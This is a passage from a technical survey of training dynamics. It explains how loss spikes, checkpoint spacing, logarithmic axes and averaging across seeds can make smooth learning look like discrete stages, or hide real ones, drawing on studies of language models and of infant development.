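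With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, Bai and colleagues saw the curvature cross the limit at step 782, but $v$ kept falling until step 845, and the effective step size grew by roughly another 37% in between. When they set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.5, $v$ followed the gradient closely, and the loss oscillated without a spike.

In a network, one direction can be unstable while the loss still falls along the others. The loss rises once the gradient lines up with the unstable direction, so Bai and colleagues track the rescaled curvature along the gradient, $g^\top\hat H g/\lVert g\rVert^2$. In a two-layer network, the largest curvature passed the stability limit at epoch 179. The curvature along the gradient passed it at epoch 184, when the loss spiked, and the loss began to fall again at epoch 206.

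They found the same pattern in a transformer of about 10 million parameters, whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the size of $v$ in the affected layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly $\beta_2$ (0.999), so new gradients were contributing almost nothing to $v$. The curvature along the gradient stayed above the limit for three consecutive steps at all seven spikes and at no other time.

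Changing the optimiser gives stronger evidence than these coincidences. A 187-million-parameter Llama-style model, trained on 100 billion tokens, had several spikes with $\beta_2=0.999$ and fewer with lower values. However, the proof covers only a one-parameter quadratic, and most of the curvature measurements used the whole dataset at every step. Bai and colleagues expect the loss landscape to contribute to spikes in large models too.

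### Spikes with other causes

The quadratic has fixed curvature, so only Adam's rescaling can cause the instability. In a catapult, described above for warmup, the curvature changes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a two-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.95. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the parameters then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the stability limit of 2.11. Researchers don't yet know whether spikes in large training runs are catapults, crossings of the stability limit or escapes from one basin of the loss landscape to another.

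Rounding can also cause a lasting rise in the loss. A language model turns its final scores, called logits, into probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam lets the average logit drift. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but between 128 and 256 the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so logits of 200.1 and 200.4 both round to 200 and get the same probability.

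In their 28-million-parameter models, trained at a very high learning rate, the run with the least precise output layer diverged first. A run with mixed precision diverged later, and one that computed the layer in 32 bits stayed stable. They call these failures time-bomb spikes because a run can look healthy for most of training before its loss rises permanently. On a plot, the turning point would look like the start of a late stage, but more precise arithmetic in the output layer removes it.

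### How a spike misleads a stage detector

Smoothing can make a loss spike look like a plateau followed by faster learning. Suppose the loss jumps by 2 nats and returns in a straight line over 40 steps, while the underlying trend falls by 0.1 nats per thousand steps. If we smooth the curve with a Gaussian window whose standard deviation is 500 steps, the smoothed loss never rises. Its descent slows to 0.06 nats per thousand steps about 500 steps before the spike, then speeds up to 0.14 about 500 steps after it. The spike would barely change a running median over 1,000 steps, because it affects only 40 of them.

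A checkpoint saved during a spike causes a different error. The model appears to lose ability and then, by the next checkpoint, to learn faster than at any other point in the run, although it has only recovered what it had before. If a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a 40-step spike has a 4% chance of including one, and ten such spikes have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one.

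An automatic detector can prefer this recovery to a real gain. To locate breaks in a score $f$, Chen and colleagues choose the step $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

If successive checkpoints score 50, 51, 52, 62, 63, 64, 48, 65 and 66, the formula gives 9 at the start of the lasting ten-point gain and 33 at the checkpoint that scored 48, so it places the break at the spike. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their BERT study by using only checkpoints from the first 300,000 of a million steps, when training was numerically stable for every seed.

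Developers can flag spikes before they look for stages. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, uses a robust z-score, which measures how unusual the current loss is compared with recent values, and counts any score above 5 as a spike. Most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, when researchers also expect many real transitions. That pattern is not reliable, though, since only 52% of spikes in the 32-billion-parameter model of *K2-Horizon* (2026) came in the first 40%.

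The simplest way to tell a spike from a real transition is to extend the trend from before the jump and see whether the loss returns to it. Saved optimiser states provide another check, since a fall in $v$ at the rate $\beta_2$ just before the jump points to the mechanism described by Bai and colleagues. A third check is to repeat the run with other seeds. A real transition should recur with the same change in ability, while a spike will often be absent or occur at a different step.

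Skipping the batches around a spike is a less informative test. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues did this and restored an earlier optimiser state, but the spikes returned later. The batch may therefore only trigger an instability that is already present. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, adding learnable scale factors to the normalisation layers greatly reduced the brief spikes. The task was the same, so those spikes were not a necessary part of learning it.

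### When a spike leaves a lasting change

The training loss can recover even when the model has changed. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer to find marked items in sequences, with 1,800 training examples and 200 test examples, and sorted its spikes by their effect on both losses:

| Type of spike | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | both losses falling | both resume their fall |
| Benign | training loss very low, test loss high | test loss drops quickly |
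| Malignant | both losses low | training loss keeps falling, test loss stalls |
| Catastrophic | both losses low | neither recovers |

In all four cases, the curvature along the gradient crossed the same limit, so researchers cannot infer a spike's effect from its trigger and have to compare held-out performance before and after the spike. A benign spike can coincide with a real boundary, since the model does better on new examples afterwards, even though an instability may have determined when the boundary occurred. Bai and colleagues could not predict which spikes would help and which would do harm.

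The timing of a disturbance may matter. Chen and colleagues trained some BERT models with an initial penalty on attention to grammatically related words, then removed it. The models were worst when the penalty ended during an abrupt transition, and better when it ended well before or after. The researchers suggest that a bad optimiser step during such a transition could do lasting damage. They changed the loss function and did not induce a spike, so this is only indirect evidence about spikes.

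### The two outlier runs in PolyPythias

Two language-model runs show how lasting damage appears in a training map. *PolyPythias* covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model had visible loss spikes. These two runs were also the only outliers in final accuracy, more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one of four benchmarks. Their accuracy also dropped suddenly during training.

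The other 48 runs moved through five states in a fixed order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, then jumped to the fifth instead of making the usual move to the fourth. They jumped while the largest singular values of their weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input, were growing. They then fell back to earlier states, which no stable run did, and their accuracy dropped sharply at the same time.

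The outliers left the usual path long before their accuracy fell, which suggests that weight statistics could give an early warning, but so far they have not done so in practice. A regression on the time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the 410-million-parameter runs, but reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The 99% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because there were only ten runs and the two outliers supplied most of the variation. Hidden Markov models also usually assign states using the whole sequence, so later checkpoints may have influenced the label of an early one.

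*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) provides independent evidence that the damage lasted. It compares the final models by how much their predicted probabilities differ. Seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the other seeds than those were from one another. The spikes and the changed predictions occurred in the same two runs, but this does not prove that the spikes did the damage. Given the early departure in the maps, a slower problem in the weights could have caused both.

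These returns to earlier states are real changes in the weights, but they are not stages that a model of this size must pass through. Averaging the two runs with the other eight would make that distinction harder to see and could produce a dip in accuracy that no typical run has.

### Do abrupt transitions come from poor hyperparameters?

If unstable optimisation can make the loss jump, it might also cause some of the abrupt changes that researchers interpret as learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that such transitions may come mainly from poor hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) and might vanish with the right architecture and optimiser. The argument goes back to experiments on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later.

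Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to weights that start too large. Networks with large weights can fit the training examples in many ways, but in their account the solutions that generalise lie near a particular weight norm $w_c$. If weight decay of strength $\gamma$ shrinks the norm from $w_0$, it reaches $w_c$ after a time

$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

With AdamW, this time is the cumulative learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a network that starts at twice the critical norm would need about 77,000 steps with $\gamma=0.03$ but 2,300 with $\gamma=1$. In a small test problem, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to $\gamma$, as the formula predicts, while the time to fit the training examples did not depend on $\gamma$.

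Liu and colleagues also produced grokking where it does not normally occur. They trained an image classifier on 1,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, starting from enlarged weights. It fitted the training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved only much later. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted the training set within about 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. With initial weights of the usual size, there was no such delay. Conversely, holding the weight norm at a small value almost eliminated grokking in arithmetic.

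Later work shows more clearly that grokking depends on hyperparameters than that a shrinking weight norm explains it. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), nearly all configurations grokked with weight decay of at least 1.0, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. In all 14 runs with a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation, the weight norm was lower at generalisation. However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay in addition and subtraction tasks where the norm grew throughout, so a shrinking norm is not necessary. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, also treats the causal role of the norm as unclear.

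In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier normally follows a single path through its training map. When they removed batch normalisation and residual connections, two components that make training smoother, the map gained an extra state and the path split into a fast and a slow branch. Over 40 seeds, runs on the fast branch converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the slow branch after about 7,300. The images and task were the same, so the extra state came from the less stable network.

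In the arithmetic task described earlier, a more stable training recipe removed the optional states and most of the delay, but the model still learned the rule. It isn't entirely clear what this recipe was, because the paper's text mentions a smaller batch and a figure caption mentions a lower learning rate.

Chen and colleagues defend their result mainly by pointing out that it recurs. The steep drop in loss and the grammatical changes appeared with every seed they trained and in MultiBERTs, a separate set of BERT runs. This makes a chance spike very unlikely, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about hyperparameters. MultiBERTs used largely the same recipe, and a poor setting shared by every run would produce the same abrupt change in all of them.

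Induction heads answer this objection better because, as described earlier, they form with and without warmup and over a wide range of batch sizes. The BERT transition still needs to be tested in stable runs with other learning rates and values of $\beta_2$. If the grammatical ability still appeared in those runs but its score rose gradually, the original settings would explain why the change was abrupt but not why the ability developed.

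## Checkpoint spacing and the choice of time axis

The choice of when to save checkpoints or which time axis to plot results against can also make smooth learning look like a sequence of stages, even though neither choice affects the model.

### What two checkpoints can establish

Suppose a model scores 20 on a test at steps 3,000 and 4,000, and 80 at steps 5,000 and 6,000. The score rose somewhere between steps 4,000 and 5,000, but the plot would look the same whether it jumped in a single step or climbed steadily over the whole thousand. The checkpoints put only an upper limit on how long the change took.

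In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) dated several abilities in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, including the ability to continue a repeated string of numbers. They dated each ability to the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top choice and the checkpoint before it. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so these dates can be wrong by up to 500 steps. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The rise was short compared with the whole run of 143,000 steps, but it could have taken 10 steps or 900.

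To save computation, the researchers used a binary search, which needs about eight evaluations instead of 154. A binary search is reliable only if a model never loses an ability once it has it, and they checked that this held for their tasks. If a model instead passed the test between steps 10,000 and 12,000, failed it again and then passed for good from step 60,000, the search would end near step 60,000 and miss the earlier appearance.

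The order of two events is uncertain in the same way. In these models, the attention patterns that a task needs appeared between the same two checkpoints as the ability, so their order can't be determined from the dates. Baherwani and colleagues got better evidence by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which recovered most of the missing performance.

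The observed order of two events is more reliable when they are further apart than the checkpoints. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a model's internal representations use. At all six model sizes, RankMe reached a minimum before the model learned each of three hard tasks. There were 76 to 206 checkpoints per size. Coarser sampling could shift the minimum by a few hundred steps, but the order stayed the same at every checkpoint density tested. The larger models learned easy tasks while RankMe was still falling, so the minimum did not come first for those tasks.

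Widely spaced checkpoints can miss a brief rise and fall. In the two-layer model described at the start, the local learning coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. A run that saved checkpoints only at steps 5,000 and 10,000 would have had no measurement inside that stage.

### Linear, power-of-two and mixed grids

An uncertainty of 500 steps matters much more at step 1,000 than at step 100,000, so it helps to divide each gap between checkpoints by the step at which it begins. On an evenly spaced grid, this relative gap is 100% after the first checkpoint, 10% after the tenth and 1% after the hundredth. On a power-of-two grid, it is always 100%.

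Hoogland and colleagues trained a second small transformer for 500,000 steps to solve regression problems from examples in its input. They saved checkpoints on a mixed grid, with 100 evenly spaced and 90 logarithmically spaced. The table compares that grid with two simpler ones, on the assumption that the logarithmic checkpoints start at step 1.

| Grid | Checkpoints | Gap near step 1,000 | Near step 10,000 | Near step 100,000 |
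|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5,000 steps | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Powers of two | 19 | 512 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Mixed | 190 | about 150 | about 1,500 | at most 5,000 |

On the mixed grid, each logarithmic checkpoint comes about 16% later than the one before. From about step 31,000, the evenly spaced checkpoints are closer together than the logarithmic ones, so they limit the gaps between checkpoints late in the run.

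A purely logarithmic grid works well if later changes take proportionally longer, but some do not. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text. A typical token's loss stayed high, fell over a limited range of steps and then stayed low. Early and late falls had much the same shape when aligned by their midpoints. A late fall therefore takes about as many steps as an early one and could easily fit between two checkpoints on a power-of-two grid.

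These falls happen at different times, so their average is a smooth curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns against treating a loss curve without a visible bend as evidence that no transition occurred. It recommends measuring each ability separately at every checkpoint, but this helps only if the checkpoints are close enough together. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) uses ten logarithmically spaced checkpoints for each of three models, and acknowledges that a finer grid would separate transitions that this one merges. If ten such checkpoints span a thousandfold range of training, for example, each comes about 2.2 times as late as the one before.

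### How a logarithmic axis produces an S-curve

Many learning curves are roughly exponential. They rise fastest at the start and then level off:

$$y(t)=1-e^{-t/\tau},\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{1}{\tau}e^{-t/\tau}$$

The slope falls from the first step onwards, so the curve has no inflection. On a logarithmic axis, horizontal distance measures $\ln t$, and the slope becomes

$$\frac{dy}{d\ln t}=t\,\frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{t}{\tau}e^{-t/\tau}$$

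On a logarithmic time axis, the slope starts near zero, peaks at $t=\tau$ and returns to zero, which makes an S-curve. The curve reaches 10% of its total rise at $0.105\tau$ and 90% at $2.303\tau$, a ratio of about 22, or about 1.3 factors of ten. Changing $\tau$ shifts the curve along the axis without changing its shape.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives a simple model that behaves this way. A learner meets one of $K$ equally common situations at each step, masters it at the first encounter and never forgets it. After $t$ steps, the expected share of situations mastered is $1-(1-1/K)^t$, which is close to an exponential with $\tau=K$. With 1,000 situations, the numbers are:

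| Step | Share mastered (%) | Gain since the row above (points) | Gain per 100 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | | |
| 32 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| 316 | 27.1 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 36.1 | 5.3 |
| 3,162 | 95.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 4.2 | 0.06 |

The rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, where learning seems to take off after step 100 and peak near step 1,000. The last column shows that learning slows throughout. Novikov adds that an exponential can also turn into an S-curve when researchers replace a continuous measure with a pass mark, or a time with its reciprocal.

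An S-curve on a logarithmic axis is weak evidence of a transition unless it is unusually steep. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) identifies a phase transition in a billion-parameter Pythia model between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Over that range, the model's accuracy on a test of grammatical agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90%. But the token count grew by a factor of 31, and an exponential improvement from the first step would be spread over about as wide a range. The model's internal activations also changed markedly over the same range, which confirms that the model learned a great deal but not that it did so abruptly.

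Between steps $t$ and $2t$, an exponential that began at step 0 makes $x-x^2$ of its total gain, where $x=e^{-t/\tau}$. This fraction is never more than a quarter, so an ability that makes more than a quarter of its total gain between two neighbouring power-of-two checkpoints isn't following such an exponential.

Induction heads probably pass a test of this kind. In the two-layer model, most of the circuit's development took place while the number of training tokens grew by a factor of 2.4. An exponential can make at most about a third of its total gain over such an interval.

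Wang and colleagues' S-curves do not depend on a logarithmic axis either, because the researchers fitted them against the ordinary step count. Many tokens showed a long initial plateau, which a plain exponential lacks. However, the researchers chose to fit an S-curve and do not claim that it describes the dynamics exactly.

Even on a linear axis, warmup can produce an S-curve. The cumulative learning rate grows with the square of the step number during a linear warmup of $W$ steps. If an ability improves exponentially on that clock, with $\tau$ now counted in steps at the peak rate, its curve during warmup is

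$$y(t)=1-e^{-t^2/(2W\tau)}$$

This curve starts flat and is steepest at step $\sqrt{W\tau}$ if $\tau$ is shorter than $W$, or at the end of warmup if $\tau$ is longer. During warmup, the curve can achieve as much as 47% of its total gain in one doubling of the step count, so the quarter rule applies only to runs without warmup or to curves plotted against cumulative learning rate.

Linear axes can also mislead in loss curves. A loss that falls as a power of $t$ looks steep at first and then flat, with an apparent elbow in between. If we plot ten times as many steps, the curve keeps the same shape apart from its vertical scale. The elbow then appears at a step ten times as late, so it cannot mark a change in the model.

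### Measures that compare neighbouring checkpoints

Some researchers look for stage boundaries by measuring how far a model's parameters have moved since the previous checkpoint. This distance depends on the gap $\Delta$ between checkpoints. If the parameters drift steadily in one direction at speed $v$, the distance is $v\Delta$, so doubling the gap doubles the distance. If they move in a random walk, steps in different directions partly cancel and the typical distance is $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}$, so doubling the gap multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

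With both kinds of movement, the mean squared distance is

$$v^2\Delta^2+\sigma^2\Delta$$

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. At the changeover, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumps tenfold if the model drifts steadily, and about 3.2-fold if it follows a random walk, even though the training dynamics have not changed. If checkpoints are saved at powers of two, the distance grows at every checkpoint, so training seems to speed up continuously.

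Dividing the distance by the gap corrects the first case but not the second. Under a random walk, the distance per step would drop to about a third at the changeover, replacing a false rise with a false fall. Comparing checkpoints that are equally far apart is safer, even if this means leaving some out. If the checkpoints are close enough together, researchers can also measure the distance over gaps of several lengths to see which kind of movement dominates.

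The same problem affects the formula that Chen and colleagues used to locate breaks, which subtracts the last gain in a score from the next one. If a score rises by one point every 100 steps, the formula gives zero when checkpoints are evenly spaced, but it gives $10-1=9$ when the gap between checkpoints grows from 100 steps to 1,000. This is the same value it gave for a genuine ten-point gain in the earlier example. Training maps can have this weakness too, because an ordinary hidden Markov model measures time in checkpoints rather than steps.

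### Finding plateaus in the local learning coefficient

The procedure that finds the stage boundaries in the two-layer model depends on both the checkpoint grid and the time axis. Hoogland and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient using the same batches and the same random noise at every checkpoint, which already makes the curve smoother. They then fit a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve, to the estimates and calculate its slope with respect to $\log t$. They use the logarithm because the coefficient, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.

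A boundary falls wherever this slope is zero. At a peak or a trough, the slope changes sign, so the point is easy to find. But a curve can also flatten and then continue in the same direction without its slope reaching zero. For these cases, the researchers accept a point if the slope's absolute value is below a set tolerance and at a local minimum. The second condition stops a single plateau from producing a row of adjacent boundaries.

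They say the result is sensitive to four choices: the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the time axis is $t$ or $\log t$, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

The choice between $t$ and $\log t$ does not affect peaks and troughs. The two slopes differ only by the factor $t$, so when one is zero the other is too. It can create or remove the other kind of plateau, though. Take a quantity that is the sum of two exponentials, one with a time constant of 100 steps and one with 10,000:

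$$y(t)=\left(1-e^{-t/100}\right)+\left(1-e^{-t/10000}\right)$$

In linear time, the slope falls continuously, so it has no local minimum and the procedure finds no boundary. With respect to $\ln t$, the slope peaks near steps 100 and 10,000, at about 0.38 and 0.37, and drops to 0.07 between them, near step 640. The procedure places a boundary near step 640 with a tolerance of 0.1 but finds none with a tolerance of 0.05. The boundary separates a period dominated by the fast process from one dominated by the slow process, but no new process starts there, because both began at step 0.

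Checkpoint spacing and smoothing affect how noisy the estimated slope is. If each estimate has a random error of size $s$ and neighbouring checkpoints are $\delta$ apart in $\ln t$, the slope between them has an error of about $\sqrt{2}\,s/\delta$. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, $\delta$ is 0.105 at step 900 but only 0.0025 at step 40,000, so for the same $s$ the unsmoothed slope is about 40 times as noisy at the later step. Without enough smoothing, the slope will cross zero many times by chance, but too much smoothing can erase a short plateau.

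Late boundaries were the least reliable. In three of the five seeds, the procedure split the fifth stage further. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from these splits because the estimates are very noisy late in training. In a one-layer model, the procedure placed an additional boundary near step 400, after which the coefficient fell until step 900. The researchers did not investigate the cause. Independent measures do support the boundary at step 900, when the one-layer model had learned which token tends to follow which, just as the two-layer model had.

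### A search for a transition in linear time

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition without using a logarithmic axis. They used five seeds to train a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters, divided them into words and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

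The training and validation losses were smooth, but several measures of the generated text changed at about the same time. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply. Hong and Hong place the transition between steps 230 and 250 and conclude that the model reorganised abruptly.

A logarithmic axis cannot have produced this result, but warmup could have contributed to it. Hong and Hong report no learning rate, schedule, batch size or checkpoint interval. If warmup ended near step 240, an ability that improves smoothly with cumulative learning rate could improve fastest at exactly that point in all five seeds. They also use "epoch" and "step" interchangeably. With batches of 64 128-character passages, one epoch of this text would take about 134 steps, so the transition could come more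 than a hundred times later if they mean epochs rather than steps.

The estimates of when the transition occurs also differ somewhat. Two of the statistics have their cusps between steps 230 and 250, but the number of distinct correct words grows fastest between steps 250 and 400. The paper describes step 300 as approaching the transition and step 350 as within it.

One of the main statistics may also change smoothly for a purely arithmetical reason. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. Counts of independent rare events follow a Poisson distribution, for which this ratio is 1. The ratio for correct words began near 1 and fell, while the ratio for incorrect words began below 1 and rose towards 1. They interpret these opposite changes as a sign of reorganisation.

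But every word is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts in a window always add up to 21. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$. The ratio of variance to mean is then $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. As the model improves, $p$ rises, so the first ratio falls from 1 and the second rises towards 1, however gradual the improvement. The two ratios are therefore not independent evidence of a transition.

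This calculation does not explain the cusps or the peak in incorrect words. Their sharpness could come partly from the program's default of always choosing the most probable character when generating text. A small change in probability could then replace one common fragment with another throughout the sample. Measuring the model's probabilities for whole words would avoid these abrupt switches.

### A measured parallel in infant development

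Developmental psychologists have measured how much sparse observation distorts a learning curve. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues asked the parents of 11 infants to record every day which of 32 motor skills their child had performed, such as standing for three seconds without support. This produced 261 usable daily records. The researchers then removed days to imitate less frequent observation, filled each gap with the last recorded value, and repeated this for every possible starting day.

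| Observation interval | Average number of changes between absent and present | Records that look like a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11.7 | 16% |
| Weekly | 2.5 | 59% |
| Monthly | 1.2 | 93% |

Most infant skills came and went for weeks before they became reliable, but with monthly observation nearly all of them seemed to appear suddenly. One infant switched between standing and not standing 21 times and another only once, yet their records looked the same when observations were two weeks apart. Adolph and Robinson (2011), in *Sampling Development*, report that even observing every second day instead of every day cut the share of changes detected from 100% to 57%.

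The average error in the estimated age at which a skill became stable also rose, from 6 days with weekly observation to 15 days with observation every 30 days. At the longer interval, 59% of the estimates were too late. This bias arises partly because gaps were filled with the previous value, so a new skill appeared only at the next observation. The midpoint that Baherwani and colleagues used avoids this bias for a single change.

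Sparse observation can make sudden changes in a continuous quantity look gradual. Adolph and colleagues describe earlier research in which infants grew as much as 1.65 centimetres in a day, with days or weeks of no growth between spurts. Measurements taken every few months turn these spurts into the smooth curves of a standard growth chart.

The percentages don't carry over to language models, because infants' performance varies with mood and opportunity, whereas Baherwani and colleagues did not find models losing the abilities they tested. The method does carry over well. Anyone with the full set of checkpoints from the two-layer model could apply it by keeping every tenth or hundredth checkpoint, varying the starting point and counting the remaining stage boundaries.

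### Placing checkpoints and refining a boundary

Adolph and colleagues recommend a coarse first pass to find the period of change, followed by observations as frequent as is practical. They also advise starting the dense observations before the first apparent onset, because sparse estimates tend to be late. For a training run, a reasonable first grid keeps the relative gap small early on and limits the absolute gap later:

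$$t_{k+1}=t_k+\min(0.1\,t_k,\ 1000)$$

This spacing takes about 163 checkpoints from step 10 to step 100,000. An even grid with the same 10% gap at step 100 would need 10,000. The gap grows gradually until step 10,000 and then stays constant, so the spacing does not cause a sudden jump in comparisons of neighbouring checkpoints. The developers should choose the numbers so that the point where the gap stops growing does not coincide with a change in the schedule.

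Storage usually limits how many checkpoints a run can save. A full checkpoint for Adam contains the weights and two running averages. At 32 bits per number, this comes to 12 gigabytes for a billion-parameter model, or about 2 terabytes for 163 checkpoints. Saving only the weights, at 16 bits, takes a sixth of the space. A run can therefore save weights often and full checkpoints occasionally.

Developers can use the full checkpoints to locate a boundary more precisely later. If a score jumps between steps 40,000 and 41,000, they can restart from the last full checkpoint before the jump, with the same data order and random state, and save every 10 steps. Before using the new checkpoints, they should confirm that the repeated run matches the original at step 41,000, because small numerical differences can grow during training. If the score crosses a threshold only once, binary search can find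 the crossing with few evaluations. To tell whether the change was gradual or the score went back and forth, they need to evaluate all the new checkpoints.

Many published models come only with weights at fixed steps, so researchers cannot repeat the training run exactly. They should report the boundary as an interval between two checkpoints instead of a single step. They can also repeat the analysis twice, once with only the odd-numbered checkpoints and once with only the even-numbered ones. If the boundary shifts by more than the wider spacing can explain, or appears in only one of the two sets, the checkpoints are too sparse to establish it.

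## Variation between seeds

A boundary in a single run may be specific to that run's seed. Averaging several runs guards against this, but it can hide a sharp change that occurred in every run.

Suppose ten runs with different seeds each jump from a score of 0 to 100 in one step, at times spread evenly from step 10,000 to step 50,000. A researcher who trains only one seed might report a boundary near step 14,000, while a colleague using another seed might report one near step 41,000. Both would describe their own run correctly, but neither step is a property of the training recipe. The mean score across all ten runs rises by 10 points about every 4,400 steps, which looks like a steady climb over 40,000 steps on an ordinary plot.

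### How an average hides a jump

When each of $n$ runs makes one jump of height $h$, the mean score at step $t$ is

$$\bar y(t)=h\,\frac{N(t)}{n}$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of runs that have already jumped. The mean therefore describes how the dates are spread and says almost nothing about how long each change took. If every run needed 2,000 steps for its rise, the mean would look much the same. The mean also has corners near steps 10,000 and 50,000, which could pass for stage boundaries although they only mark the earliest and latest runs.

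The median is more informative here. It stays at 0 until about step 27,800, stays at 50 for about 4,400 steps and then reaches 100, whereas the median of ten gradual curves would rise gradually. The individual scores at a single checkpoint are even more informative. At step 30,000, five runs score 0 and five score 100, so no run is near the mean of 50.

Psychologists have warned about this problem in the learning curves of animals and people since the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of how neuroscientists interpret such curves. In 1956 the psychologist William Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* explains his rule that a curve keeps its shape if every parameter stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on time. This holds for logarithms of the form $a\log t$ but not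 for an exponential $a+be^{-ct}$, because the rate $c$ is inside the exponent. A jump fails to keep its shape for the same reason if its timing varies.

The distortion can produce a different law of learning. If the rate $c$ varies between learners according to an exponential distribution with mean $\bar c$, the average of their curves $e^{-ct}$ is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ct}\,\frac{1}{\bar c}\,e^{-c/\bar c}\,dc=\frac{1}{1+\bar c\,t}$$

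which is a power law, though every learner is exponential. Something similar seems to have happened with human practice. According to the same chapter, a long-accepted power law gave way to an exponential once researchers fitted individuals instead of averages.

The chapter also simulates 100 learners who stay at chance for very different lengths of time and then improve at nearly the same constant rate. Their average appears to rise smoothly from the first trial, although no individual learner improves this way. The simulation imitates a 1953 experiment in which Hayes trained rats to tell brightnesses apart, and its results are almost identical to his.

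Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that the familiar gradual learning curve was largely a product of group averaging, and that individual animals often change abruptly. But when Harris followed their suggestion of fitting a curve to each animal separately, he found that rats often began to respond after a delay and then increased their responses relatively gradually. A smooth average can come from either sudden or slow learners, so the individual curves are needed to tell which occurred. Those curves are noisier, and Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, weigh the risks of relying on individual fits against those of relying on averages.

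### Aligning runs on the event

Hayes's remedy was to line the learners up before averaging them. If $T_i$ is the step at which the event occurs in run $i$, the aligned average at a distance of $s$ steps from the event is

$$\bar y(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i(T_i+s)$$

In the ten-run example this is 0 for every negative $s$ and 100 from $s=0$ onwards, so the jump reappears. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, showed the same thing with 50 simulated learners that each improved suddenly, at widely varying times. When they then aligned data from people learning to sort patterns by a rule, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points from one six-trial block to the next.

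However, aligning learning curves at an event can also create a false jump. Suppose a learner always has a 75% chance of answering correctly and is tested in blocks of six questions, and the event is the first block with at least five correct answers. Every earlier block has fewer than five correct answers, so those blocks average 59%. The event block has at least five, so it averages 89%. The aligned curve therefore jumps by 30 points even though the learner hasn't improved.

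Smith and Ell checked for this artefact by simulating 676 kinds of learner whose true accuracy before and after the event was known. They concluded that the jump in people's accuracy was almost entirely real, because someone who answers 55% of questions correctly seldom passes by luck. A simpler safeguard for a language model is to use half of the test questions to find the event and average the scores on the other half. The learner who never improves would then score 75% both before and after the event.

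Researchers can also average training steps instead of scores. For each run, they note the steps at which the score has made 10%, 50% and 90% of its total gain, then average each of the three across runs. In the ten-run example, all three averages are step 30,000, so the change stays abrupt. This method adapts Vincent averaging, which the textbook chapter describes for response times. It only works for runs that complete the change, since a run that never acquires the ability has no such steps to average.

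### Abilities that appear at different steps

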